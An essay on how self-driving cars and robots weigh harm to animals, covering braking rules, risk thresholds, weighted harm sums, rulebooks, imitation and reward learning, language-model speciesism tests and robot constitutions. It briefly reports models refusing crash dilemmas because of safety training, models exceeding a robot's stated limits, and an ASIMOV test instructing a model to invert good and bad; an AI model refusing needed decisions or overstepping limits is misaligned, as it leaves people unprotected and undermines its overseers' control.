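A fox can suffer as much in Bavaria as in Switzerland, so the different judgments can't both be right about how much its life matters, but both could work as traffic rules. Drivers need to know what the car in front is likely to do, and a country can meet that need by discouraging hard stops for small animals or by requiring longer gaps between cars.

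This gives designers a moral reason to obey even a rule they think undervalues animals. If drivers in Germany rely on the car ahead not to stop suddenly for a fox, a company that secretly programs its cars to stop that way puts those drivers at risk. The company can campaign for a different rule and meanwhile program its cars to slow down earlier and more gently.

Lawmakers have aims besides working out what animals are worth. Kriebitz (2022) describes ethics codes and state rules for driverless cars as attempts to address public concerns and build trust in the technology. The German commission chose a simple ranking partly because the cars of 2017 couldn't reliably predict the consequences of a crash. As cars get better at this, that reason for grouping animals with property becomes weaker.

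## How a weighting can be written into a decision rule

The planning software in a driverless car compares many possible movements every second and carries out the one that scores best. An animal affects the choice only if it changes the scores. Designers could base the scoring on the animal's size, rank people strictly above animals, or use a formula that weighs one harm against another.

### Are these decisions too rare to need a rule?

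Driving always carries some risk, and an automated car has to decide how much to accept and who should bear it, for example when it chooses a speed for a bend or a gap for passing a cyclist. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, answers the objection that hard choices on the road are too rare to be worth programming, though he told The Christian Science Monitor that he doesn't expect many forced choices between victims in real traffic. Even flawless cars on a road without human drivers would encounter wildlife, which American drivers hit 256,000 times in 2000.

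Braking in traffic is never perfectly safe, so software that follows the rule "avoid the cat if safe to do so" needs a number for how much added risk still counts as safe. Goodall considers this rule as part of the view that such decisions are simple.

Planning software already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them with animals in mind. The research planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds up penalties based on a path's length, smoothness, distance from obstacles and traffic violations. Suppose a planner of this kind adds 1 point for each extra metre of driving and 4 points for each 10 cm by which the car passes closer than 1 m to an obstacle. It will then drive up to 8 m further to pass a hedgehog at 60 cm instead of 40 cm.

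A limit on braking can also imply a weighting. Suppose a car never brakes hard for anything it labels a small animal, even when hard braking would lower a cat's chance of dying from 100% to 50% and add a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring a person. Refusing to brake hard is right only if the cat's death counts for less than 1/50,000 as much as that injury. This is an implicit weighting, a ranking of harms that can be inferred from a machine's behaviour although nobody wrote it down.

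The objection therefore applies to planning for exotic crashes, but not to choosing braking settings carefully. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told The Christian Science Monitor that people focus too much on the right answer to rare dilemmas and should look for an acceptable balance of risks.

### Rules by animal size

A rule of this kind needs only an estimate of how big the animal is:

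```
if the animal is large:
    choose the movement that is safest for people
otherwise:
    keep going unless braking or steering is safe
```

Waymo's approach appears to be similar. David Margines, its director of product management, described it to the Wall Street Journal (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*). Waymo prioritises "reducing injury-causing potential" for people by avoiding collisions with large animals. For small animals, such as chipmunks and birds, its software accounts for the danger that braking or swerving can itself create. Berk leaves open which group foxes, porcupines and pets belong to.

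Waymo published a longer description of its software in December 2025, after the deaths of KitKat and the dog. A spokesperson denied that the publication was a response to bad press. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the description explains how faster and slower parts of the system predict what "other road users" will do. Jones mentions no rule for animals, so Margines's remarks still appear to be the company's most specific public account.

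Size is a practical criterion because lidar can measure it even when the camera software can't tell a fox from a dog, and because it predicts fairly well how badly a collision would hurt passengers. But Margines's reason for not braking for small animals is that braking can be dangerous, and the danger depends on the traffic, not on the animal. On an empty street, braking for a chipmunk endangers nobody. A rule that also took into account the distance to the vehicle behind would protect people just as well and save more animals.

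The size cutoff also causes problems. If "large" starts at 40 cm, a dog may count as large while it stands and as small once it lies down. A crawling toddler can be the size of a spaniel, so the rule is safe only after the software has ruled out that the object is a person.

In *Waymo hits a dog*, the No Kill Advocacy Center, an American campaign group, says it has asked for a law requiring driverless cars to brake for cats and other small animals. It argues that the technology exists but companies haven't used it. A law that required braking every time would protect animals at too great a risk to people, because the car would have to brake hard even with a motorcycle close behind. Peter Singer told Berk that a compromise favouring pets would be better than no concern for animals at all, but that such decisions need expert advice and regulation and shouldn't be left to the market.

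### Absolute priority for humans

A rule that gives people absolute priority over animals needs an estimate of the risk to people and the harm to animals for each available movement:

```
keep only the movements with the lowest risk to people
among these, choose the one with the least harm to animals
```

The second line almost never has any effect, because exact ties hardly ever occur between numbers a computer calculates to many decimal places. Suppose the software puts the chance of injuring a person at 2,000 in a billion if the car keeps its speed and 2,001 in a billion if it slows down. The first line then rules out slowing down, even if doing so would certainly save ten dogs.

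Following the rule literally would also stop the car from working. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, shows this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person. A car that strictly obeyed this law couldn't brake suddenly, because that might give its passengers whiplash. It might not even leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk.

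Every company therefore lets its cars accept some risk to people so that passengers arrive sooner. Suppose a company also ranks animals strictly below people. Its software treats a minute's delay as equal to a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious injury, adds delay and injury risk together, and considers animals only when two movements have the same total. If two movements carry the same injury risk, the software will choose one that saves a tenth of a second over one that spares a hundred dogs. The company may have wanted to put human safety first, but its rule also puts passengers' time above any number of animals' lives.

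### Priority above a risk threshold

A risk threshold, a level of added human risk below which other considerations decide, removes this problem. The rule needs the same estimates as before and a limit, R:

```
find the movement with the lowest risk to people
keep every movement that adds no more than R to that risk
among these, choose the one with the least harm to animals
```

If R is a 1 in a million chance of a serious injury, the car in the earlier example can slow gently for the dogs, because doing so adds only a 1 in a billion chance.

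Any value of R creates an arbitrary cutoff. With R at 1 in a million, the car would accept an added risk of 0.9 in a million to cut a pigeon's chance of death from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but it would refuse an added risk of 1.1 in a million to save five dogs. Below the cutoff, it would also ignore the risk to people, so it might add a risk of almost R for a trivial benefit. Designers can fix that by weighing both harms below the cutoff, but they then need an animal weight as well as a threshold.

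A planner may make ten decisions during one encounter. If each decision can add a risk of 1 in a million, the encounter can add almost 10 in a million, so the limit should cover the whole encounter.

Risks that people already accept offer some guidance on where to set the limit. According to Goodall, vehicles on US roads were in a fatal crash about once per 65 million miles in 2009. Under a limit of 1 in 65 million, sparing an animal would never add more risk of a fatal crash than driving one more mile. Most people can judge the risk of driving a mile more easily than a probability, though the comparison doesn't prove that the limit is right.

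Designers might also set R at the smallest difference in risk that their software can reliably measure. That is sensible for a single decision, but a difference too small to measure in one car can still mean more people are injured across a large fleet.

### A weighted sum of expected harms

Goodall's paper on crashes gives a simple formula for scoring a possible movement, X:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

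Here x is a possible outcome, P(x | X) is its probability if the car makes that movement, and s(x) is its severity. The car multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability, adds up the results and picks the movement with the lowest total. Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part and the severities the most morally difficult.

With one possible injury to a person and one animal at risk, the formula becomes:

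score = chance of serious human injury + w × the animal's chance of dying

The animal weight, w, is now relative to a serious injury instead of a human death. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hard braking for a dog adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone suffers a serious injury. It also cuts the dog's chance of dying by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The break-even weight, at which braking and not braking come out equally good, is:

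w = added human risk ÷ reduction in the animal's chance of dying = 0.0001 ÷ 0.6 = 1/6,000

The car should brake hard if the dog's death is more than 1/6,000 as bad as a serious human injury. The table shows how the answer changes with other invented inputs.

| Situation | Added risk of serious human injury | Expected dog deaths avoided | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 1/6,000 |
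| Almost no traffic behind | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 1/600,000 |
| Motorcycle close behind | 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 1/60 |
| Dog probably too close to save | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1/1,000 |
| Software only half sure it is a dog | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1/3,000 |
| Three dogs together | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 1/18,000 |

The traffic behind the car matters most here because it changes the added risk by a factor of 10,000. A company that wants better decisions about dogs may therefore gain more from accurately measuring the gap to the vehicle behind than from refining its estimate of a dog's chances of survival.

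For a deer, the calculation must include how passengers benefit from not hitting it. If avoiding the collision spares them a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious injury, the net added risk in the original example falls by half and the break-even weight becomes 1/12,000. If it spares them a chance greater than 1 in 10,000, the car should brake even if the deer has a weight of zero.

The result also depends on which movements the software compares. Suppose gentle braking would cut the dog's chance of dying from 0.9 to 0.6 and add only a 1 in 200,000 chance of a serious injury. Gentle braking is then better than no braking if w is above 1/60,000, and hard braking is better than gentle braking only if w is above about 1/3,200. With a weight of 1/5,000, gentle braking is best, but a designer who compared only hard braking with no braking would make the car brake too hard.

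A weighted sum needs accurate probabilities, because any error in them directly affects the decision. It also sets no limit on the harm to people that saving enough animals could justify. If a toad's death had 1/1,000 the weight of a serious injury to a person, saving more than 1,000 toads would justify an action that was certain to cause such an injury. Designers who find that unacceptable can cap the risk to people.

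Minimising total harm can also be unfair. Goodall points out that a car following this rule, if it had to hit one of two vehicles, would hit the one with better crash protection. If it measured harm by the cost of the damage, it might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Similarly, if weights reflected what owners would pay, a car that had to hit one of two dogs would hit the one with the poorer owner.

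### Ordered rules that allow ties

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for more severe violations. For example, a rule against hurting people could measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies.

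A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that can be incomplete. Some rules rank above others, some rank equally, and some pairs have no stated order. The software compares two outcomes, x and y, as follows:

```
x is at least as good as y if,
    for every rule that x violates more than y does,
    there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less
```

If every rule has its own place in a single list, this amounts to absolute priority from top to bottom.

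Suppose a rulebook puts harm to people first, harm to animals and property damage below that with no order between them, and delay last. A car can graze a plastic bollard, which causes $300 of damage and leaves a dog with a 0.1 chance of dying, or stay on course, which damages nothing but leaves the dog with a 0.7 chance. If the risk to people is the same either way, the rulebook doesn't rank the two outcomes.

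The developer can then complete the ranking by putting animals above property, which makes the car graze the bollard. The developer can also rank the two rules equally and merge them into a weighted sum, in which case the car grazes the bollard if the dog's life is worth more than $500 ($300 ÷ 0.6).

An incomplete ranking lets a regulator fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues think regulation should set the priorities about safety and liability after an informed public debate, and engineers shouldn't have to choose them. They put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion. Their cars used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals".

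If the regulator leaves out the order between animals and property, however, the developer decides it, and the public may never find out how. The top rule can also cause the same trouble as absolute priority, because a tiny difference in human risk overrides everything below it. Designers can avoid this by making the top rule measure only the risk above a threshold:

violation = max(0, added human risk − R)

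Censi and colleagues use a function of this form for passing distance. The car violates the rule only when it gets closer to an obstacle than a set limit.

Adding animals to a finished rulebook is harder. A new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing rankings only if it goes at the bottom. An engineer who puts it there because that is easiest ranks animals below passenger comfort and arrival times, even though no one has decided that animals matter less.

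### Adding animals to a risk-based planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that combines a risk limit with a weighted sum. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path, multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. If at least one path stays within a "maximum acceptable risk", the software rejects those that exceed it. It then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress, follows the best one for a single time step, and repeats the process.

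The planner's harm calculation has no term for animals and excludes property damage. Harm runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is a collision that hurts no person. The car might still avoid a dog because it looks for paths without collisions, but it would treat the dog like any other obstacle. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) also leaves animals out. Its system rates injuries to a pedestrian and to the car's occupants on a common scale and steers towards the less severe outcome.

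Adding an animal term to the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues would be simple:

J_animal = Σ w × p × H

J_total = J_risk + J_animal + J_comfort + J_mobility

For each animal, p is the probability of hitting it, H is the harm to it, and w is its weight. The animal term should stay separate from J_risk, which combines several principles designed for people.

One of the planner's principles is to reduce the average risk to road users. If a passenger and a cyclist have risks that add up to 0.02, the average is 0.01. Including eight pigeons in no danger would lower it to 0.002, so the two people's safety would count for a fifth as much against comfort and speed. Another principle penalises the worst harm that could happen, however unlikely. A pigeon that would certainly die if hit has a harm of 1, so it would outrank a cyclist whose possible harm is 0.4. The planner also gives less weight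 to the risks of people who break traffic rules, which makes no sense for animals such as deer because they can't understand the rules.

Harm to animals would also need its own formula. The planner estimates injuries from the change in speed during a collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 20 kg dog, the dog's speed changes by about 49 km/h. But the formula that converts this change into harm comes from American data on injured people, and a change in speed can't be used to estimate the harm when a wheel rolls slowly over a cat.

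When the planner can't find an acceptable path, it minimises risk alone, leaving out comfort and progress. If J_animal were also left out then, people would have priority in an emergency, as the German commission's rule 7 requires, while animals would still count in ordinary driving.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Compared with a version that protected only the car, it shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so real results could differ, but the test suggests that changing the cost function can change who bears the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when it minimises risk, and these could in principle include a dog's.

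### Where the weights could come from

None of these formulas specifies the value of w. Possible sources of a weight can be compared on a common scale, such as money. The US Department of Transportation values a serious injury at 10.5 per cent of a death, or about $1.2 million if a death is valued at $11.6 million. On that scale, the break-even weight of 1/6,000 in the braking example puts the dog's life at about $200.

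Lost life-years are the simplest measure. If a dog would have lived another 8 years and a person another 40, the dog loses a fifth as much time. The main criticism of this measure is that it treats a year of a dog's life as equal to a year of a person's. It would also rank people by age, which German law forbids driverless cars from doing.

A welfare range can adjust for differences between species. It estimates the span between the best and worst experiences a species can have, relative to humans. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The middle estimates were about 0.5 for pigs and 0.3 for chickens, but the estimates for pigs ran from 0.005 to just over 1. Dogs weren't included, but if their welfare range is similar to that of pigs, multiplying it by the fifth gives a weight of about 0.1 of a human death,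 or 0.001 with the low estimate.

The researchers scored species on traits that might indicate how intensely they can feel, but critics doubt that such traits measure intensity. The estimates depend heavily on the method. A dog has roughly 2 billion neurons and a person 86 billion, so neuron counts alone would suggest that a dog's welfare range is less than 0.03 of a person's.

Another approach is to ask owners what they would pay to protect their animals. In *Monetizing Bowser* (2020), Deven Carlson and colleagues asked American dog owners what they would pay for a vaccine that would lower their dog's risk of dying from canine flu. They estimated the value of a dog's life at about $10,000, or 0.0009 of the value of a human life. This measures what the dog's life is worth to its owner rather than to the dog. The estimate also rises with the owner's income, and the method gives strays no value.

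Replacement cost is usually lower still. If a similar dog costs $500, the weight is about 0.00004. Courts and insurers find this measure convenient because they can check prices, but it treats the dog as a thing that its owner can swap for another.

Weighting animals by conservation status changes which ones are protected. The values that Huijser and colleagues used for fences give a grizzly bear a weight of about 0.36 and a dog a weight of zero, because the dog's species isn't at risk. This measure doesn't account for how much an individual suffers, and it would take protection away from each animal as its species recovered.

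The next table applies these weights to a dog whose chance of dying falls by 0.6 if the car brakes hard.

| Source of the weight | Weight relative to a human death | Highest acceptable added risk of serious human injury |
|---|---|---|
| Lost life-years alone | 0.2 | Any risk |
| Life-years and middle welfare range | 0.1 | More than 1 in 2 |
| Life-years and low welfare range | 0.001 | About 1 in 175 |
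| Owners' willingness to pay | 0.0009 | About 1 in 200 |
| Replacement cost of $500 | 0.00004 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Conservation status | 0 | None |

The two highest weights show that a plausible method can have startling results. Few people would accept a 1 in 2 chance of seriously injuring a driver to save a dog. Those who refuse might be wrong, but a designer who uses such a weight needs more support for it than the product of two uncertain numbers.

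Designers can also derive weights from people's judgements about cases. Goodall describes a model funded by the US Army, called the "Metric of Evil", in which a panel of experts rates test cases and the developers adjust the weights until the model's output matches the ratings. Veterinary surgeons, road-safety experts and members of the public could rate braking examples in the same way. The resulting weights would reflect any prejudice the panel shared, but the panel would at least have considered small risks as well as certain deaths.

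### Acting when people disagree about the weights

The possible weights for a dog differ by a factor of thousands, but this often doesn't change the decision. In the original example, hard braking adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 and is justified under every weight in the table except zero. With almost no traffic behind, it would be justified even if the dog were valued at $3. With a motorcycle close behind, the break-even value rises to about $20,000. Hard braking is then still justified under the middle welfare range, but not under the low welfare range or owners' willingness to pay.

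A company can therefore program the cases where all reasonable weights lead to the same decision and focus its debate on the rest. It can also set upper and lower limits. A cap might forbid the car to add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury to spare any animal, which settles the motorcycle case. A minimum weight of 1/1,000 of a serious injury would make the car brake hard for a stray in the original example. These limits are arbitrary too, but people who disagree about the exact weight may be able to agree on them.

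For the remaining cases, designers can compare how badly each choice could turn out. The next table uses the earlier figures for no braking, gentle braking and hard braking. It shows the total harm per million encounters, measured in serious human injuries.

| Weight of a dog's death relative to a serious human injury | No braking | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 9 | 11 | 103 |
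| 1/5,000 | 180 | 125 | 160 |
| 1/100 | 9,000 | 6,005 | 3,100 |

A designer who wanted to avoid the largest possible mistake would choose hard braking, even though gentle braking is an attractive compromise because it is never the worst choice. Gentle braking causes harm equivalent to about 2,900 more serious injuries than hard braking if the highest weight is correct, while hard braking causes harm equivalent to only 94 more than no braking if the lowest weight is correct. This method therefore gives great influence to whoever proposes the highest weight, so designers have to decide which weights are credible before they use it.

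People who disagree about the weight can still agree on the decision if a better option is available. Suppose the car detects the dog earlier, so that gentle braking lowers the dog's chance of dying to 0.3 and still adds a 1 in 200,000 chance of a serious injury. The totals for gentle braking fall to 8, 65 and 3,005, which makes it the best choice at all three weights.

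## What machines learn about animals from data and written instructions

Every formula for weighing harms includes a weight for animals, w, but many newer systems have no such explicit term. They use a trained neural network, software whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, none of which is the value of a dog's life. A car controlled by such a network may still brake harder for dogs than for squirrels, so it has an implicit weighting. That weighting can come from recordings of human drivers, from rewards and penalties during training, or from text.

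### Copying human drivers

To train a car by imitation, a company records people driving and pairs the camera footage with what the driver did next. A neural network predicts the driver's action from the footage, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce its errors. After millions of examples, the car does roughly what the drivers would have done, including when an animal is in the road.

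Suppose a car learns from drivers who braked at 6 m/s² for 80 per cent of dogs and 15 per cent of squirrels, and didn't brake for the rest. The car's behaviour still depends on how its engineers turn these examples into an action.

| What the car does | Dogs | Squirrels |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes by the drivers' average | 4.8 m/s² every time | 0.9 m/s² every time |
| Copies the most common response | 6 m/s² every time | Never brakes |
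| Picks a response at random, in proportion | 6 m/s² for 80 per cent | 6 m/s² for 15 per cent |

Training that penalises the square of each error produces the first row, because predicting the average gives the lowest total penalty. That average is 0.9 m/s², though no driver in the recordings braked at that rate for a squirrel. In the second row, squirrels get no protection, although some drivers braked for them. An engineer might choose between these methods to get a smoother ride, without thinking about squirrels.

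Recordings of human driving don't show why a driver kept going when a squirrel was in the road. The driver may not have cared about the squirrel, may have had a lorry close behind, or may never have noticed the animal. A network trained on these recordings can learn about the lorry if a rear camera recorded it, but it can't tell whether the driver didn't care or didn't notice. If many drivers failed to notice hedgehogs at night, a car trained on their driving could learn to run over hedgehogs that its own sensors detect.

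The choice of recordings also affects what a machine learns. If engineers remove examples of hard braking to make the ride comfortable, they lose many examples of people braking for animals.

### Rewards and penalties

Companies can also let the software practise, often in a simulator, and score what it does. Suppose a car loses 1,000 points for hitting a person, 10 for hitting anything else and 0.5 for each hard stop. These penalties imply a weight for animals, even though nobody wrote one. Under them, hitting a dog is a hundredth as bad as hitting a person, and as bad as hitting a traffic cone or making 20 hard stops. Braking hard improves the car's expected score only if it cuts the chance of hitting the dog by more than 5 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 10).

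The implied weight isn't low. If every hit were fatal, it would be more than ten times the weight based on what owners would pay to protect their dogs. But the engineers may have been thinking of cones when they chose 10 points.

Other details of the simulator affect how the car treats animals. If the simulator registers collisions only above a certain force, the car may lose no points for rolling slowly over a cat. If it contains no animals, the car's response to a real dog depends on whether the network treats the dog more like a pedestrian or a carrier bag. Even engineers who know every penalty can't be sure how the car will behave, because it may have practised too few encounters with animals to learn the behaviour the penalties favour. Tesla's reward for safer driving around small animals could help, but its size alone therefore wouldn't show how much weight the car gives to animals.

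### What language models pick up from text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or give instructions. In some robots, one model describes the camera image in words, a language model chooses a task, and other software moves the arm or wheels. The later steps can't protect a cat asleep on a chair if the description leaves it out. Even if the description includes the cat, the language model's choice of task may reflect attitudes towards cats in its training text.

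In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff and Bossert (2022) argue that AI systems learn bias against animals from data in which it is common, and then help make that bias seem normal. They are particularly concerned about farmed animals. Singer and Tse are co-authors on the version published in 2023.

Hagendorff later helped to test language models for this bias in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as a hunter's praise of pheasant shooting. On average, the models labelled 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but 34 per cent morally wrong. They labelled statements about fur morally wrong more often than statements about meat (49 against 28 per cent), and statements about rabbits more often than statements about sheep (69 against 27 per cent).

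Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat won't regard 34 per cent as a failure. The differences in how models respond to each species are more informative for robots. In a separate test, researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused 95 per cent of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but approved or raised no objection 59 per cent of the time for pigs, cows and chickens. A robot that relied on such a model might take more care around a dog than around a hen. These tests used only text, so they don't show how a robot would move.

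Jotautaitė and colleagues say they can't be certain where the bias comes from. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) offers stronger evidence that text can cause it. The experiment changed one feature at a time in passages about animal welfare and trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each version. Nine of the ten features significantly changed the model's answers. Hedged wording and vivid sensory description made its answers less favourable to animals. Detailed descriptions of suffering that are meant to help animals may therefore have the opposite effect on a model, though larger models may respond differently.

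### Language models and crash dilemmas

Several teams have given language models choices like those people faced in the Moral Machine. The largest of these tests, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covered 75 model versions with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Most judged 10,000 written scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Larger models answered more like people, but a model ten times as large was only about 21 per cent closer to human preferences.

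That figure combines nine preferences, including humans over pets, young over old and more lives over fewer. A model could therefore match people's preferences more closely overall but less closely on humans versus pets.

The answers may also be unstable. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, asked models to answer as people with different backgrounds and found that the answers varied more than real people's do, especially across political views. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer because of their safety training, which makes sense in a chat but would leave a car moving without a decision.

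Jotautaitė and colleagues tested larger groups of animals, which reveal more about how much weight models give each animal. They asked seven models, 50 times per dilemma, whether to rescue a boat carrying people or one carrying dogs or pigs. The models nearly always chose to save one person, even over 100 animals, and favoured people more strongly than American adults did. The models' answers, like the adults', imply that an animal has less than 0.01 of a person's weight.

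The same models responded differently when the choice was between a sick person and a sick chimpanzee. When both were described as having equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, whereas people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was described as having greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured it. Mentioning mental abilities may have made them seem important. A designer who used these tests to learn how the models value animals would get two incompatible answers.

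### From answers to actions

Other tests examine whether models consider animals in everyday advice. AnimalHarmBench (Kaņepājs et al., 2025) uses both Reddit questions and artificial ones, and another model grades the answers. A separate test, ANIMA, was also called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026, according to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026). It has 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. The later MANTA adds three rounds of pressure to see whether a model stops considering animals. All three tests grade written answers.

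Developers can train a model to show more concern for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77 per cent on ANIMA, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on example conversations. But the gain disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A robot maker that adapts such a model to household tasks could therefore erase this concern by accident.

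The test closest to real decisions let models spend a customer's money. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings in 13 scenarios, with varied prices, ratings and order of options, and recorded 156 results per model. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the two worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, about 19 per cent.

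Random choice is a harsh comparison because the researchers made the harmful option the best match for each request. A customer who asks for an authentic Seville spectacle may well want a bullfight, and nobody has measured what human travel agents would book. But a robot told to clear a garden path quickly can face a similar conflict, because the option that best fits the instruction may crush a toad.

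When the instructions described the travel company as caring about animals, the models avoided animal exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often, with an average increase of 48 points. The models could evidently take animals into account but often didn't unprompted. This test covers actions in software, so it doesn't show whether the same instruction would make a robot move more carefully.

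### A robot constitution

Google DeepMind wrote an early rule about animals for robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that used 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months and recorded 77,000 attempts at tasks. For each scene, one model described what was there and named five objects. A language model then proposed tasks, and a check rejected unsuitable ones. Both the proposal and the check included a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. One rule read: "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things."

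The rule is meant to stop the robot from choosing to pick up a dog or poke a cat. To test the constitution, the researchers set up five scenes containing lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people. Only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible without the constitution or the second check, compared with 25 of the 30 remaining tasks when the constitution was used at both steps. The researchers didn't report results for the toy animals separately. In a sample from normal operation, the second check caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14.

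The robots didn't apply the rule literally. Plants are living things, but the instructions for the second check listed watering a plant as an acceptable task. The language model had to infer from examples like this one what the rule was supposed to cover.

The rule also applies only when the robot chooses a task. Wiping a table doesn't involve an animal, so the robot is allowed to start, but a cat could then jump onto the table. The constitution doesn't specify how the arm should respond. Ahn and colleagues relied on other protections, including a pause if the force on a joint became too high, an emergency stop button and a person watching. A force limit protects a large dog better than a kitten, which may not push back hard enough to trigger it.

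For a car, a ban on tasks involving animals is either useless or impossible to follow. A trip to the airport isn't a task involving animals, so the ban permits it but gives no guidance on what to do about a dog on the way. If the ban covered any task that might lead to meeting an animal, the car could never drive. The ban also contains no weight or threshold for deciding how much risk to the driver behind is acceptable when braking for an animal.

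### The ASIMOV tests

DeepMind researchers later generated constitutions automatically. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) also introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests based on altered photographs, hospital injury reports and written dilemmas. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and the researchers compare its answer with people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution and 87.7 per cent with a 128-rule constitution. When the researchers told the model to treat good as bad, agreement fell to 33.6 per cent without the constitution but only to 80.9 per cent with it.

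Some generated rules mention animals indirectly. One tells the robot to prioritise the safety of "humans and other living beings", which gives no guidance when protecting a dog endangers a person. In a live video test, a model using a rule against harming living things objected to cutting an egg. Sermanet and colleagues consider this a moral judgement that people disagree about, rather than a plain mistake, and recommend that people edit such rules to fit local values. The main scores combine all kinds of situations, so they don't show how well models protect animals.

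The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, is even less informative about animals because it draws its accidents from American hospital records. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) defines physical safety as avoiding harm to people, property and the robot, so a pet counts at most as property.

The results still show that text alone can be misleading. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of 319 written scenarios. On 287 videos, Claude's accuracy at recognising risks was 27 per cent lower than on text, and GPT-5's was 40 per cent lower. In a third test, with 164 images, models had to point to objects a particular robot could safely handle. They broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

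Timing was another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when somebody could have prevented an injury were off by an average of about 0.75 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 10 m in that time.

These image and video tests did not involve a moving robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, points out that a single physical action can immediately change the danger, which a fixed question can't capture. DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026). A useful next test would include animals as possible victims and have a real or simulated robot respond as they move.

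### Is common human judgement good enough?

A company could reply to Hagendorff and Bossert that a machine should share ordinary attitudes to animals. Most people care more about dogs than rats, and engineers who "correct" the training data would replace the public's values with their own.

This reply has some merit, but training doesn't reliably reproduce what the public thinks. The language models favoured people more strongly than human adults did in the boat dilemmas, but less strongly in the chimpanzee dilemmas. Internet text also gives more weight to the views of people who write a lot about animals than to those of people who write nothing.

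Driving data raises a different problem, because drivers may take less care around wildlife than they say they do. A car trained on recordings of their driving would copy what they do, including mistakes they regret. If a company wants its cars to follow public opinion, it should ask people directly and write down the result.

### Rules, learning and separate checks

A company can combine learned and written rules by having a neural network plan a car's movements and separate software check them against the written rules.

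| Design | Where the priority for animals is | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | In text or code | People can read, debate and change them | They miss cases that nobody foresaw |
| Learned behaviour | Spread across the network | It can handle unfamiliar situations | Retraining can change it without anyone noticing |
| Learned planner with a separate check | A minimum in the check, the rest in the network | Outsiders can inspect the minimum | The check needs good detection and a safe alternative |

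Some robots already divide the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting, alongside simpler systems that prevent collisions. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before the robot carries it out. They didn't build it, but they tested the idea on seven dangerous driving situations, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign, none of which involved an animal. A second model judged 71.4 per cent of cases correctly without a constitution or special instructions, and several versions with a constitution judged every case correctly.

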